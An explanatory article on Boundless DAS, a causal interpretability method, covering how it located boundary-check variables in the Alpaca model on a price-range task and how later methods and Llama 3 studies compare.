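# Boundless DAS and the search for causal variables in the Alpaca language model

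## What would show that a language model follows a particular algorithm?

Boundless DAS is a method for finding the part of a language model's internal state that plays the role of a variable in a simple algorithm. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Interpretability at Scale* (NeurIPS 2023). They used it to study how a model called Alpaca determines whether a price lies between two bounds. They concluded that Alpaca computes two true-or-false values, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "Yes" when both are true.

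Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) released Alpaca in March 2023. They made it by further training LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable responses, which they had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. This cost less than $600. Alpaca was meant to give academic researchers an easily accessible model that followed instructions about as well as the closed commercial ones, which they had lacked until then.

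Several procedures solve the price problem perfectly. One compares the price with each bound in turn. Another calculates the midpoint between the bounds and checks whether the price is within half the bracket's length of it. These two procedures give the same answer to every possible prompt, so Alpaca's answers alone can't show which of them, if either, it uses. Each is a candidate algorithm, a small causal model with named variables that researchers propose as an explanation of how the network does the task.

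The evidence therefore has to come from inside the model. Alpaca splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers. After each layer, it has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A location is one layer and one token position. Anyone who thinks that Alpaca computes the variable "the price is above the lower bound" should be able to identify a location, and something in the hidden state there, that functions as that variable.

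### Why reading a value out is not enough

One could start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state. If the probe predicted almost without error whether the price was above the lower bound, that would show that the hidden state contains this information, but not that any later layer uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from those networks with roughly 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks for which tense did vary in training. Much of the information came from pretrained word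 vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to around 60%.

A probe can also be less accurate on vectors that affect a model's answer than on vectors that don't. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In the model's last layers, a probe could read the count from the vectors for patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement flipped the answer.

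Language models show the same mismatch. In one case described in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. They found this mismatch even though the probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, the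 study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers can learn whether a network uses a value by changing the value and seeing what happens to the output. In an interchange intervention, the new value is one that the network itself has produced. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this method to BERT, an earlier language model, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, with modest success. At one promising location out of 36, BERT behaved as their candidate algorithm predicted on four subsets of the examples, the largest of which contained 98 examples.

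*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure with a network that adds three digits. The candidate algorithm adds the first two digits, then adds the third to their sum.

1. Take a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). The ordinary answers are 6 and 15.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set its intermediate sum to the value it takes on the source input, 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm finishes with the base input's own third digit and gives 9 + 3 = 12. This is the counterfactual output.
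3. Run the network on the source input and save the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum.
4. Run the network on the base input, paste the saved part in at the same location, and let the network finish.

If the network now outputs 12, the pasted part has behaved, for this pair, like the sum of the first two digits. The answer would have stayed at 6 if the network did not use that part, and would have been 15 if the part held the grand total.

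Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. It depends on an alignment, a proposed match between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares two procedures. One intervenes on the network and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The other translates the intervention first and carries it out in the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network when both procedures always give the same result. The network may contain any amount of machinery that the algorithm leaves out.

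That standard is all or nothing, and real networks seldom meet it exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the counterfactual output. Write *b* for the base input and *s* for the source input. Let *N*(*b*, *s*) be the network's answer after the swap, and *A*(*b*, *s*) the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. With *n* possible inputs and one swapped variable,

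IIA = (1 / *n*²) × Σ *match*(*b*, *s*), summed over all pairs of *b* and *s*,

where *match*(*b*, *s*) is 1 if *N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*) and 0 otherwise. Swapping *k* variables from *k* different sources makes it a sum over *k* + 1 inputs, and the divisor becomes *n* to the power *k* + 1. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

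Researchers can copy a subspace, which is a set of directions in the hidden state, instead of individual neurons. They do this in Alpaca, using Boundless DAS to learn which directions to copy.

### The price-tagging task

Each prompt follows Alpaca's standard template, which has a short preamble, an instruction, an input, and a heading for the response. The instruction is to "say yes only if it costs between" two dollar amounts, "otherwise no". The input is a price, such as "3.50 dollars", and the response is a single token, "Yes" or "No". All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99. Wu and colleagues kept the gap between the bounds to at least 2.50 and at most 7.50, because outside that range Alpaca made too many mistakes for them to study how it solves the task.

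Within the range Alpaca answered 85% of prompts correctly, averaged over more than 300 rounds of 1,000 random prompts. (A tutorial notebook by Wu (2023), *Boundless DAS*, shows 92% on 5,000 prompts, so the 85% is best taken as a rough figure.)

The researchers chose price tagging, an easy task, because it has an intermediate step and the model could do it. A simpler question such as "Does it cost more than 2.50?" has no intermediate step, since the comparison is already the answer. In early 2023, they tested mathematics, logic, question answering and code on public models, including Vicuna, Dolly, StableLM and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA and GPT-J, and mostly struggled to find multi-step problems that models of 7 to 30 billion parameters could handle.

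In the paper's example of its training data, the test swaps the left boundary check, a variable that is true when the price is above the lower bound.

| Run | Price | Bounds | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.50 | 2.50–7.50 | False | True | No |
| Source | 9.50 | 3.50–8.50 | True | False | No |
| Base with the source's left check | 1.50 | 2.50–7.50 | True (copied) | True | Yes |

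Two inputs with the answer "No" combine to give "Yes", which is the wrong answer to the base prompt because 1.50 does not lie between 2.50 and 7.50. To pass, Alpaca must give this answer, as it would if it had wrongly computed that 1.50 is above the lower bound.

The choice of prompt pair matters because some pairs can rule out a less interesting explanation. Alpaca must determine whether to answer "Yes" or "No" somewhere before the response, and a search might find a subspace that encodes only that answer. If the base run would have produced "No" anyway, copying in a "No" answer still produces "No". Copying in the source's price also produces "No", because 9.50 is above the base prompt's upper bound of 7.50, so this pair can't distinguish the two explanations.

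Other pairs of base and source inputs are less discriminating. A price can lie below, inside or above its bounds, so there are nine combinations of base and source. The code in Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, lists the correct output for each combination after a swap of the left check. The table compares those outputs with those of an otherwise perfect network in which the subspace carried only the final answer or had no effect.

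| Base price | Source price | Left check swapped | Subspace carries the final answer | Subspace has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | No | No | No |
| Below | Inside | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Below** | **Above** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |
| Inside | Below | No | No | Yes |
| Inside | Inside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside | Above | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above | Below | No | No | No |
| Above | Inside | No | Yes | No |
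| Above | Above | No | No | No |

A subspace that carries the final answer fails in only three of the nine rows, and so does a subspace that has no effect. The bold row, which includes the 1.50 and 9.50 example, is the only one where both fail.

The notebook's code picks "Yes" or "No" as the counterfactual output with equal chance, then picks at random among the rows that produce it. Under that scheme, a subspace carrying only the final answer would have an IIA of 65%, and so would a subspace that did nothing. An IIA in the sixties would therefore not be evidence of a boundary check.

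### What a perfect score would license

Wu and colleagues argue that if Boundless DAS reached an IIA of 100% for a candidate algorithm, researchers could assert that they had found a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". For example, if Alpaca computes both boundary checks, an algorithm that specifies only the left check and leaves the rest to the output step is also correct, but less detailed.

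The guarantee also depends on all the interventions, and it is rarely possible to run them all. Geiger and colleagues could do so for a hand-built network that compares shapes, because its 81 possible inputs give only 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. The price task, with amounts counted to the cent, allows about 250 million prompts and about 60 quadrillion pairs. The Alpaca study tested each alignment on 1,000 held-out examples. A perfect score on such a sample would be strong evidence about the remaining pairs, but it would not meet the theorem's condition.

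None of the candidate algorithms can match Alpaca perfectly over all pairs, because they never make mistakes and Alpaca does. The match already fails when a prompt that Alpaca gets wrong serves as both base and source. Wu and colleagues therefore expected only partial support even for the right hypothesis. A candidate algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's errors could in principle reach 100%, but they did not have one.

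A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Boundless DAS looks for directions in the hidden state, so it could miss a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they think of. Stanford NLP's own project page, *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), acknowledges that the method can rank proposed alignments against one another but supports no firm conclusion about those that fail. If every search for a midpoint variable scored low, that would count somewhat against the midpoint algorithm, but Alpaca might still compute a midpoint in a form that the search cannot detect.

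## How does Boundless DAS find a variable, and what must still be searched by hand?

Boundless DAS builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Before DAS, researchers swapped groups of neurons, which works only if each variable is represented by its own separate set of neurons. DAS instead looks for directions in the hidden state, each of which can involve many neurons.

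### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "A and B" using two hidden neurons. It takes 1 for true and 0 for false, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the variable to swap is A. Copying A from the source makes both values true in the candidate algorithm, so the counterfactual output is "true".

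Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron holds a mixture of A and B. The first neuron's value rises from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum reaches only 1.54 and the network still outputs "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees separates A from B, and the first coordinate is then exactly A. Copying that coordinate from the source run and undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

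In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. Write *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) for the hidden states at one location in the base run and the source run. DAS replaces *h*(*b*) with

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹ [ (1 − *w*) ∘ *R* *h*(*b*) + *w* ∘ *R* *h*(*s*) ].

Here *R* is an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles. The mask *w* has a 1 for each of the *k* coordinates to copy from the source and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula rotates both hidden states, takes *k* coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. For each pair of inputs, the candidate algorithm supplies the counterfactual output, and gradient descent adjusts *R*, but not the network's weights, to make the network more likely to produce that output.

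Geiger and colleagues first tried this on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether they are alike in being equal or unequal. It answers "true" to (A, A, B, B) and to (A, B, C, D), and "false" to (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the first of the network's three layers, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for that algorithm. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. (These are scores on the training data, from the best of three runs.)

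They also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 1.00, for an algorithm with one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so BERT was evidently storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 0.51, no better than guessing, so that network seemed to store the relation. A perfect score for a relation therefore doesn't show whether the network has already computed it.

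In both experiments the researchers had to choose the subspace size, *k*, before training, and the choice affected IIA. In the equality network's first layer, IIA rose from 0.88 at the smallest size they tried to 1.00 at the largest. But in BERT's layer 11, IIA for the two-variable algorithm fell from 0.92 to 0.86 when they doubled the size from 128 to 256. A subspace that is too small can leave out part of the variable, and one that is too large can include other information.

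Gradient descent cannot adjust *k* directly because *k*, the number of coordinates copied, must be a whole number. A thorough search would need a separate training run for every possible *k*, or 4,096 runs for one location in Alpaca. If each took 1.5 hours, as a run of Boundless DAS does, the search would occupy one GPU for more than eight months.

### Learning how many coordinates to copy

Wu and colleagues solved this by giving the subspace a start position *p* and an end position *q* along the rotated coordinates, both of which can take fractional values. Each coordinate *i* then gets a weight between 0 and 1:

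*w*(*i*) = σ((*i* − *p*) / *T*) × σ((*q* − *i*) / *T*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor is large for coordinates after the start, and the second for coordinates before the end. The temperature *T* controls how gradual the edges are. With a start of 2 and an end of 5, three of the coordinates get these weights:

| Temperature | Coordinate 1 (before the start) | Coordinate 4 (inside) | Coordinate 7 (after the end) |
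|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At temperature 50 the mask has nearly the same value for every coordinate in this example, and at 0.1 it is almost binary. Alpaca's hidden states are much longer, so a temperature of 50 separates their coordinates more sharply than the example suggests. For a wide subspace at that temperature, each edge of the mask takes about 220 of the 4,096 coordinates to go between 0.1 and 0.9.

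The copied coordinates must form one unbroken block, but this doesn't limit which directions can be copied, because the rotation can place any set of perpendicular directions next to one another.

The swap uses the same formula as DAS, but with fractional weights. A coordinate with a weight of 0.26 becomes a blend of 74% base and 26% source. Since the weights change smoothly as *p* and *q* move, gradient descent can now adjust the boundaries together with the rotation. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

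Loss = −Σ log *P*(*b*, *s*), summed over the training pairs,

where *P*(*b*, *s*) is the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual output after the weighted swap. If that output is "Yes" and Alpaca gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. IIA records just a match or a mismatch, so it offers no such gradual signal to follow.

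Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.10 during training. At high temperatures, coordinates far from the boundaries still affect the loss, so the boundaries can move. As the temperature falls, the blended swap approaches a real interchange intervention. For evaluation, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from copying some coordinates completely and leaving the others unchanged.

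The method can also handle several variables at once. Each variable gets its own block of coordinates under a shared rotation, and any leftover coordinates keep their base values. For simplicity, Wu and colleagues gave all blocks in an experiment the same width, so Boundless DAS did not learn a separate width for each boundary check.

### What a run costs

Each run tests one candidate algorithm at one location. It trains the boundaries and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues made three passes through 20,000 training examples in batches of 64, or about 940 updates. This took about 1.5 hours on a single A100 GPU.

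They ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the one with the highest IIA, because gradient descent can get stuck at a suboptimal rotation. That is reasonable for finding the best alignment, but it means the published scores don't represent a typical run.

Wu and colleagues say that Boundless DAS reduces the search from O(*n* × *m*) under DAS to O(*m*), where *n* is the number of coordinates and *m* the number of variables, so the number of searches no longer grows with the length of the hidden state. Each search still takes more work as the hidden state gets longer, because the matrix has *n*² entries. They estimate that Bloom-176B, whose hidden states have 14,336 numbers, would need a matrix with 205 million entries, which they consider feasible. Treating just ten of Alpaca's tokens as one long vector would take 1.6 billion entries, too many to train on an A100. Boundless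 DAS therefore works on one token at a time and could miss a variable that is spread over several.

### The searches that remain

Boundless DAS learns the width of the subspace, but the layer and token where the subspace is located must still be searched by hand. The paper's claim in its abstract that the method replaces "the remaining brute-force search steps with learned parameters" is therefore true only of the width. Wu and colleagues selected seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, numbered 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. In each layer, they trained separately on every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and on the token just before the price as a control. All their experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs, enough time for about 3,600 runs.

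People also supplied the four candidate algorithms: the left boundary check alone, both checks, the midpoint, and one that stores the two bounds as a single variable. Boundless DAS can score these algorithms but cannot generate new ones.

Later researchers have made more progress on locations than on algorithms. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of tokens with a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another computation. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the hidden states from both runs. It selects which base token should receive information from which source token and constructs a subspace for the concept. If the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it should match the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and the swap should make the model answer "France".

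Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS in Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures how well a method changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always intervenes on the entity's last token. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the training data.

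There are two reasons to discount this gain. First, HyperDAS often reads a concept from one token and writes it to another. For city names of three tokens, it took the information from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but tended to insert it at the second-to-last token of the base prompt. If the concept had one location, HyperDAS should read and write it there. When Sun and colleagues trained a variant that treats the two prompts symmetrically, the score fell to 76.9, barely above DAS. Second, much of the manual search remains. They ran HyperDAS at one layer after another and reported the best result from layers 10 to 15. They also chose the width by hand, which Boundless DAS had automated, settling on 128 coordinates after trying values from 32 to 2,048.

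Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, cut down the search over layers by testing locations cheaply before training anything. PLOT works in three steps:

1. Swap the entire hidden state at each candidate location for many pairs of inputs, and record how the network's output probabilities change. Do the same for each variable in the candidate algorithm.
2. Match variables to locations whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost.
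3. Check the most promising locations on separate data, then train DAS only at the one chosen for each variable.

Chang and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. Training DAS at every layer took 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 0.896. When PLOT chose the layers, the total time fell to 25 minutes and the average IIA to 0.875. The loss was in one variable, the position of the correct option, where IIA dropped from 0.922 to 0.881. The scores for the letter of the answer were nearly the same. In a small network that adds binary numbers, PLOT made DAS 3.6 times faster and left its IIA unchanged at 0.991.

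A twentyfold saving would have greatly reduced the computation needed for the Alpaca study, although the Gemma experiment was easier in one respect because it looked only at the last token. PLOT's first step could also go wrong where a hidden state contains several variables, because swapping all of them together may not resemble swapping any one. With both HyperDAS and PLOT, someone must still say which variable to look for.

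### How DAS compares with other methods

DAS has held up well against other ways of locating variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes five methods. Two are DAS and whole-state patching. The other three learn which neurons, principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most) or sparse autoencoder features to copy. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features without being told what to look for. Boundless DAS is not among the five methods. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

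| Method | Position of correct option | Letter of answer | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole-state patching | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

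The letter of the answer is easy to find, since copying the whole hidden state at the best layer works every time. The position of the correct option is a better test because a method has to separate it from the letter. DAS beats the next best method on this test by 17 points at its best layer. In Gemma-2 2B, however, selecting neurons did slightly better than DAS on the carry, though no method did well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable at all, or may represent it non-linearly. They also point out that DAS is the only one of the five methods that uses the candidate algorithm to construct its directions, so its overall win is no surprise. Even with DAS, they searched all the layers and a few hand-picked tokens by brute force.

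In two newer comparisons, DAS came second or tied. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. Only one team entered the contest for locating variables, and it added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler of its two versions averaged 84% on a city's continent (against 75% for plain DAS), 70% on its country (against 58%) and 72% on its language (against 63%). It did no better than plain DAS on the carry (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

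*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) introduces PSI, a method meant to reduce what people must specify. PSI needs no executable algorithm, only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. For the position of the correct option, the list is the prompt's four labels, and the rule is to choose the label at the same position as the source prompt's correct option. The training targets come from the model's answer probabilities. With the same data and training budget, PSI performed about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions, but it did worse on RAVEL.

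It would save little work on the price task. Alpaca should answer "No" both when the price is below its bracket and when it is above, so the answer doesn't show whether the left boundary check is true. Someone would have to add a separate question to measure each check and a rule for combining them, which would amount to writing the two-check algorithm in another form.

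## What did the method find in Alpaca, and has it held up in later models?

Wu and colleagues tested four candidate algorithms for the price task:

- Left boundary: check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the rest to the output step.
- Both boundaries: check the price against each bound, and answer "Yes" if both checks are true.
- Midpoint distance: find the midpoint between the bounds, and answer "Yes" if the price is within half the bracket's length of it. The researchers searched only for the midpoint.
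- Bracket identity: store the two bounds together as one variable, and let the output step compare the price with them.

All four answer every prompt correctly. They come apart only when a swap mixes values from two prompts. Take two pairs of prompts as an example. In the first pair, the base prompt asks whether 1.50 lies between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source prompt asks whether 9.50 lies between 2.00 and 5.00. In the second pair, the base prompt asks about 4.00 between 2.00 and 9.00, and the source prompt asks about 3.00 between 5.00 and 8.00. The counterfactual output depends on which variable the swap copies:

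| Variable copied from the source | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Left check | Yes | No |
| Right check | No | Yes |
| Midpoint | Yes | Yes |
| Bracket | No | No |

In the first pair, for instance, copying the midpoint puts the source's 3.50 into the base run. The base price of 1.50 is 2.00 away from 3.50, within the base bracket's half-length of 2.50, so the answer becomes "Yes". Because no two rows of the table are the same, a subspace that passes both tests for one variable must fail at least one test for each of the others.

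Alpaca's own accuracy on the task was 0.85. The best IIA at any location was:

| Candidate algorithm | Best IIA | Floor | Share of the way from the floor to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 114% |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 103% |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 48% |

The floor is the score Wu and colleagues got with a random rotation instead of a learned one. It differs between algorithms because a swap changes the correct answer more often for some variables than for others. A score can exceed 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects one of Alpaca's mistakes.

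Each score comes from 1,000 test examples, so chance could move it by 0.02 or 0.03. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 0.70 and 0.72, but not the gap between the boundary algorithms and the other two. The floor of 0.50 may be too low, because under the sampling scheme in Wu's notebook, a subspace with no effect would score 0.65 in an otherwise perfect network. The scores of 0.90 and 0.86 are high even compared with 0.65.

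The low scores are harder to interpret. Both the midpoint and the bracket depend only on the instruction, so Alpaca could store either on a token well before the price, where Wu and colleagues did not search. Bracket identity is also compatible with the boundary checks, since a model could store the bracket first and then check the price against it.

### Where the checks appear

The prompt is 82 tokens long, numbered from 0 to 81, and the price comes near the end. For the boundary algorithms, Wu and colleagues found high scores in the lower layers at and just after the price tokens, where scores peaked at token 75, and in the upper layers at the end of the prompt. Scores fell suddenly at tokens 76 to 79, and most of the remaining locations scored near the bottom of the range. The midpoint and bracket algorithms had middling scores almost everywhere.

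Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes computing the checks around layer 10 at token 75 and later copies the results to the final token, where it produces its answer. The pattern fits this account, but they tested only every fifth layer, so "around layer 10" could be off by a few layers. Separate swaps at the two places also don't show that information moves from one to the other.

In a follow-up notebook on "voting mechanisms", Wu and colleagues observe that several locations align well with the same variable. At layer 15, they gave tokens 75 and 80 conflicting values of the left check, each from a different source prompt. Alpaca's answer tended to follow token 75, though they call this result tentative.

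The effect of a swap at token 75 is also puzzling. In Wu's tutorial for pyvene, a public software library for such interventions, a swap at layer 15 and token 80 alone reached an IIA of 0.96. Token 75 still held the base prompt's value in those runs, and about a third of the pairs required the swap to change the answer, so the value at token 80 must usually have determined the answer. Perhaps a value pasted in at token 75 has a stronger effect than the one Alpaca puts there itself. Neither notebook tests this.

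The tutorial is also the public reproduction of the left-boundary result, with 8,000 training examples instead of 20,000 and a training time of 23 minutes. Its score of 0.96 is higher than the paper's 0.90, but Alpaca was also more accurate on the tutorial's sample (0.92 against 0.85). Wu wrote both the paper and the tutorial, so the reproduction shows that the code works but is not an independent replication.

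### Do the alignments survive a change of prompt?

A rotation with 16.8 million entries could fit quirks of its training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested alignments trained on one kind of prompt on another kind, without retraining. They also correlated the scores across locations with those from the main experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

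| Test | Algorithm | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed bracket (training) | Left boundary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| A new bracket | Left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant prefixes | Both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True/False" answers | Both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets right | Both boundaries | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
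| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong | Both boundaries | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the new bracket, the alignment was trained on prompts that all asked about 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested on prompts that asked about 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. IIA did not fall. This rules out an alignment that works only for the dollar amounts in its training prompts, such as one that encodes "above 5.49". Both brackets are 3.00 dollars wide, though, so the test doesn't show whether the alignment would work for a bracket of a different width.

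The prefixes were 20 short sentences from GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." They add a distraction and shift the rest of the prompt to new positions. IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a drop small enough to be due to chance, so the alignment doesn't depend on the exact text or position of the prompt.

In the "True/False" test, the instruction asked Alpaca to say "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best IIA was again 0.83. A subspace that stored only the word "Yes" would have failed this test. One that stored the more abstract "the price is in range" could have passed, but the high scores in the main experiment are already evidence against that possibility. Scores did drop at the last token in the top three layers, and excluding those locations raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca combines the checks with the specific answer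 words only near the end of its computation.

The test on prompts that Alpaca gets wrong is the weakest of these. Wu and colleagues point out that the accuracy of 0.71 is far above zero, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is a poor comparison, because there are only two answers and any swap that changes Alpaca's wrong answer produces the right one. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence. It shows that swaps work at much the same locations, which counts against the idea that Alpaca's errors come from an entirely different process.

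### How wide are the subspaces?

Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs and tracked the learned width during training to see how much of the hidden state a check needs. The width shrank to zero in the failed runs. In the successful runs, it settled at what they describe as 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 coordinates, and IIA stayed steady as the width shrank.

The exact width is uncertain. According to the caption of the paper's graph, a value of 1 stands for only half the hidden state. If the reported 5–10% comes straight from the axis, the true width would be 2.5–5% of the hidden state, or about 100 to 200 coordinates. The training loss in Wu's tutorial code also includes a penalty for wide subspaces that is missing from the paper's formula. If the published runs also used that penalty, the widths show how few coordinates are enough to pass the test, and Alpaca may spread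 the same information over more.

### The same task in Llama 3

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the price task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their prompts asked "Does the following item cost between" two amounts, with all prices between 0 and 20 dollars, and the model answered 96% correctly. They adopted the two-check algorithm from the Alpaca study and did not test the alternatives, the midpoint and the bracket. Their work therefore shows how useful the checks are in a second model, but not whether they work better than the alternatives there.

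They used DAS to find the two checks at the whole-dollar part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 and 12 for the upper bound. These are close to layer 10 in the Alpaca study, and both models have 32 layers. They chose these layers because the subspaces there best predicted the model's errors, so each check may first appear in other layers. A single direction was apparently enough for each check, far fewer than in Alpaca. But they picked the number of directions by trying powers of two, and the two studies differ in model, prompt and token, so the contrast may be weak evidence about the models themselves.

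Huang and colleagues also noticed a possible shortcut in Llama 3. If the price is below the lower bound, the model seems to reach "No" without checking the upper bound, which fits the order of the layers. If so, the two-check algorithm is slightly wrong for this model, since that algorithm always computes both checks. Swapping the lower-bound check could still work, because it happens early enough for the model to go on and make the second check. But if researchers copied the upper-bound check from a source prompt whose price is below its bracket, there would be no value to copy. Wu and colleagues did not break down their score of 0.86 by type of pair, so it isn't known whether Alpaca takes the same shortcut.

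The main purpose of Huang and colleagues was to predict when the model would answer wrongly. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a new prompt and extract the parts of its hidden states that should hold the checks.
2. Paste each check into a number of other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. See how often the model then gives the answer that the two-check algorithm predicts. If it usually does, the model has probably computed the new prompt's checks properly, and its answer is probably right.

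They compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own output) and with probes they trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The scores are AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Original prompts | Different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (best version) | 0.804 | 0.631 |
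| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the hidden states that hold the checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On the original prompts, an ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation, and training one requires no knowledge of boundary checks. The probe lost this advantage when Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with another currency's symbol. The model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%, but the probe's performance fell almost to chance.

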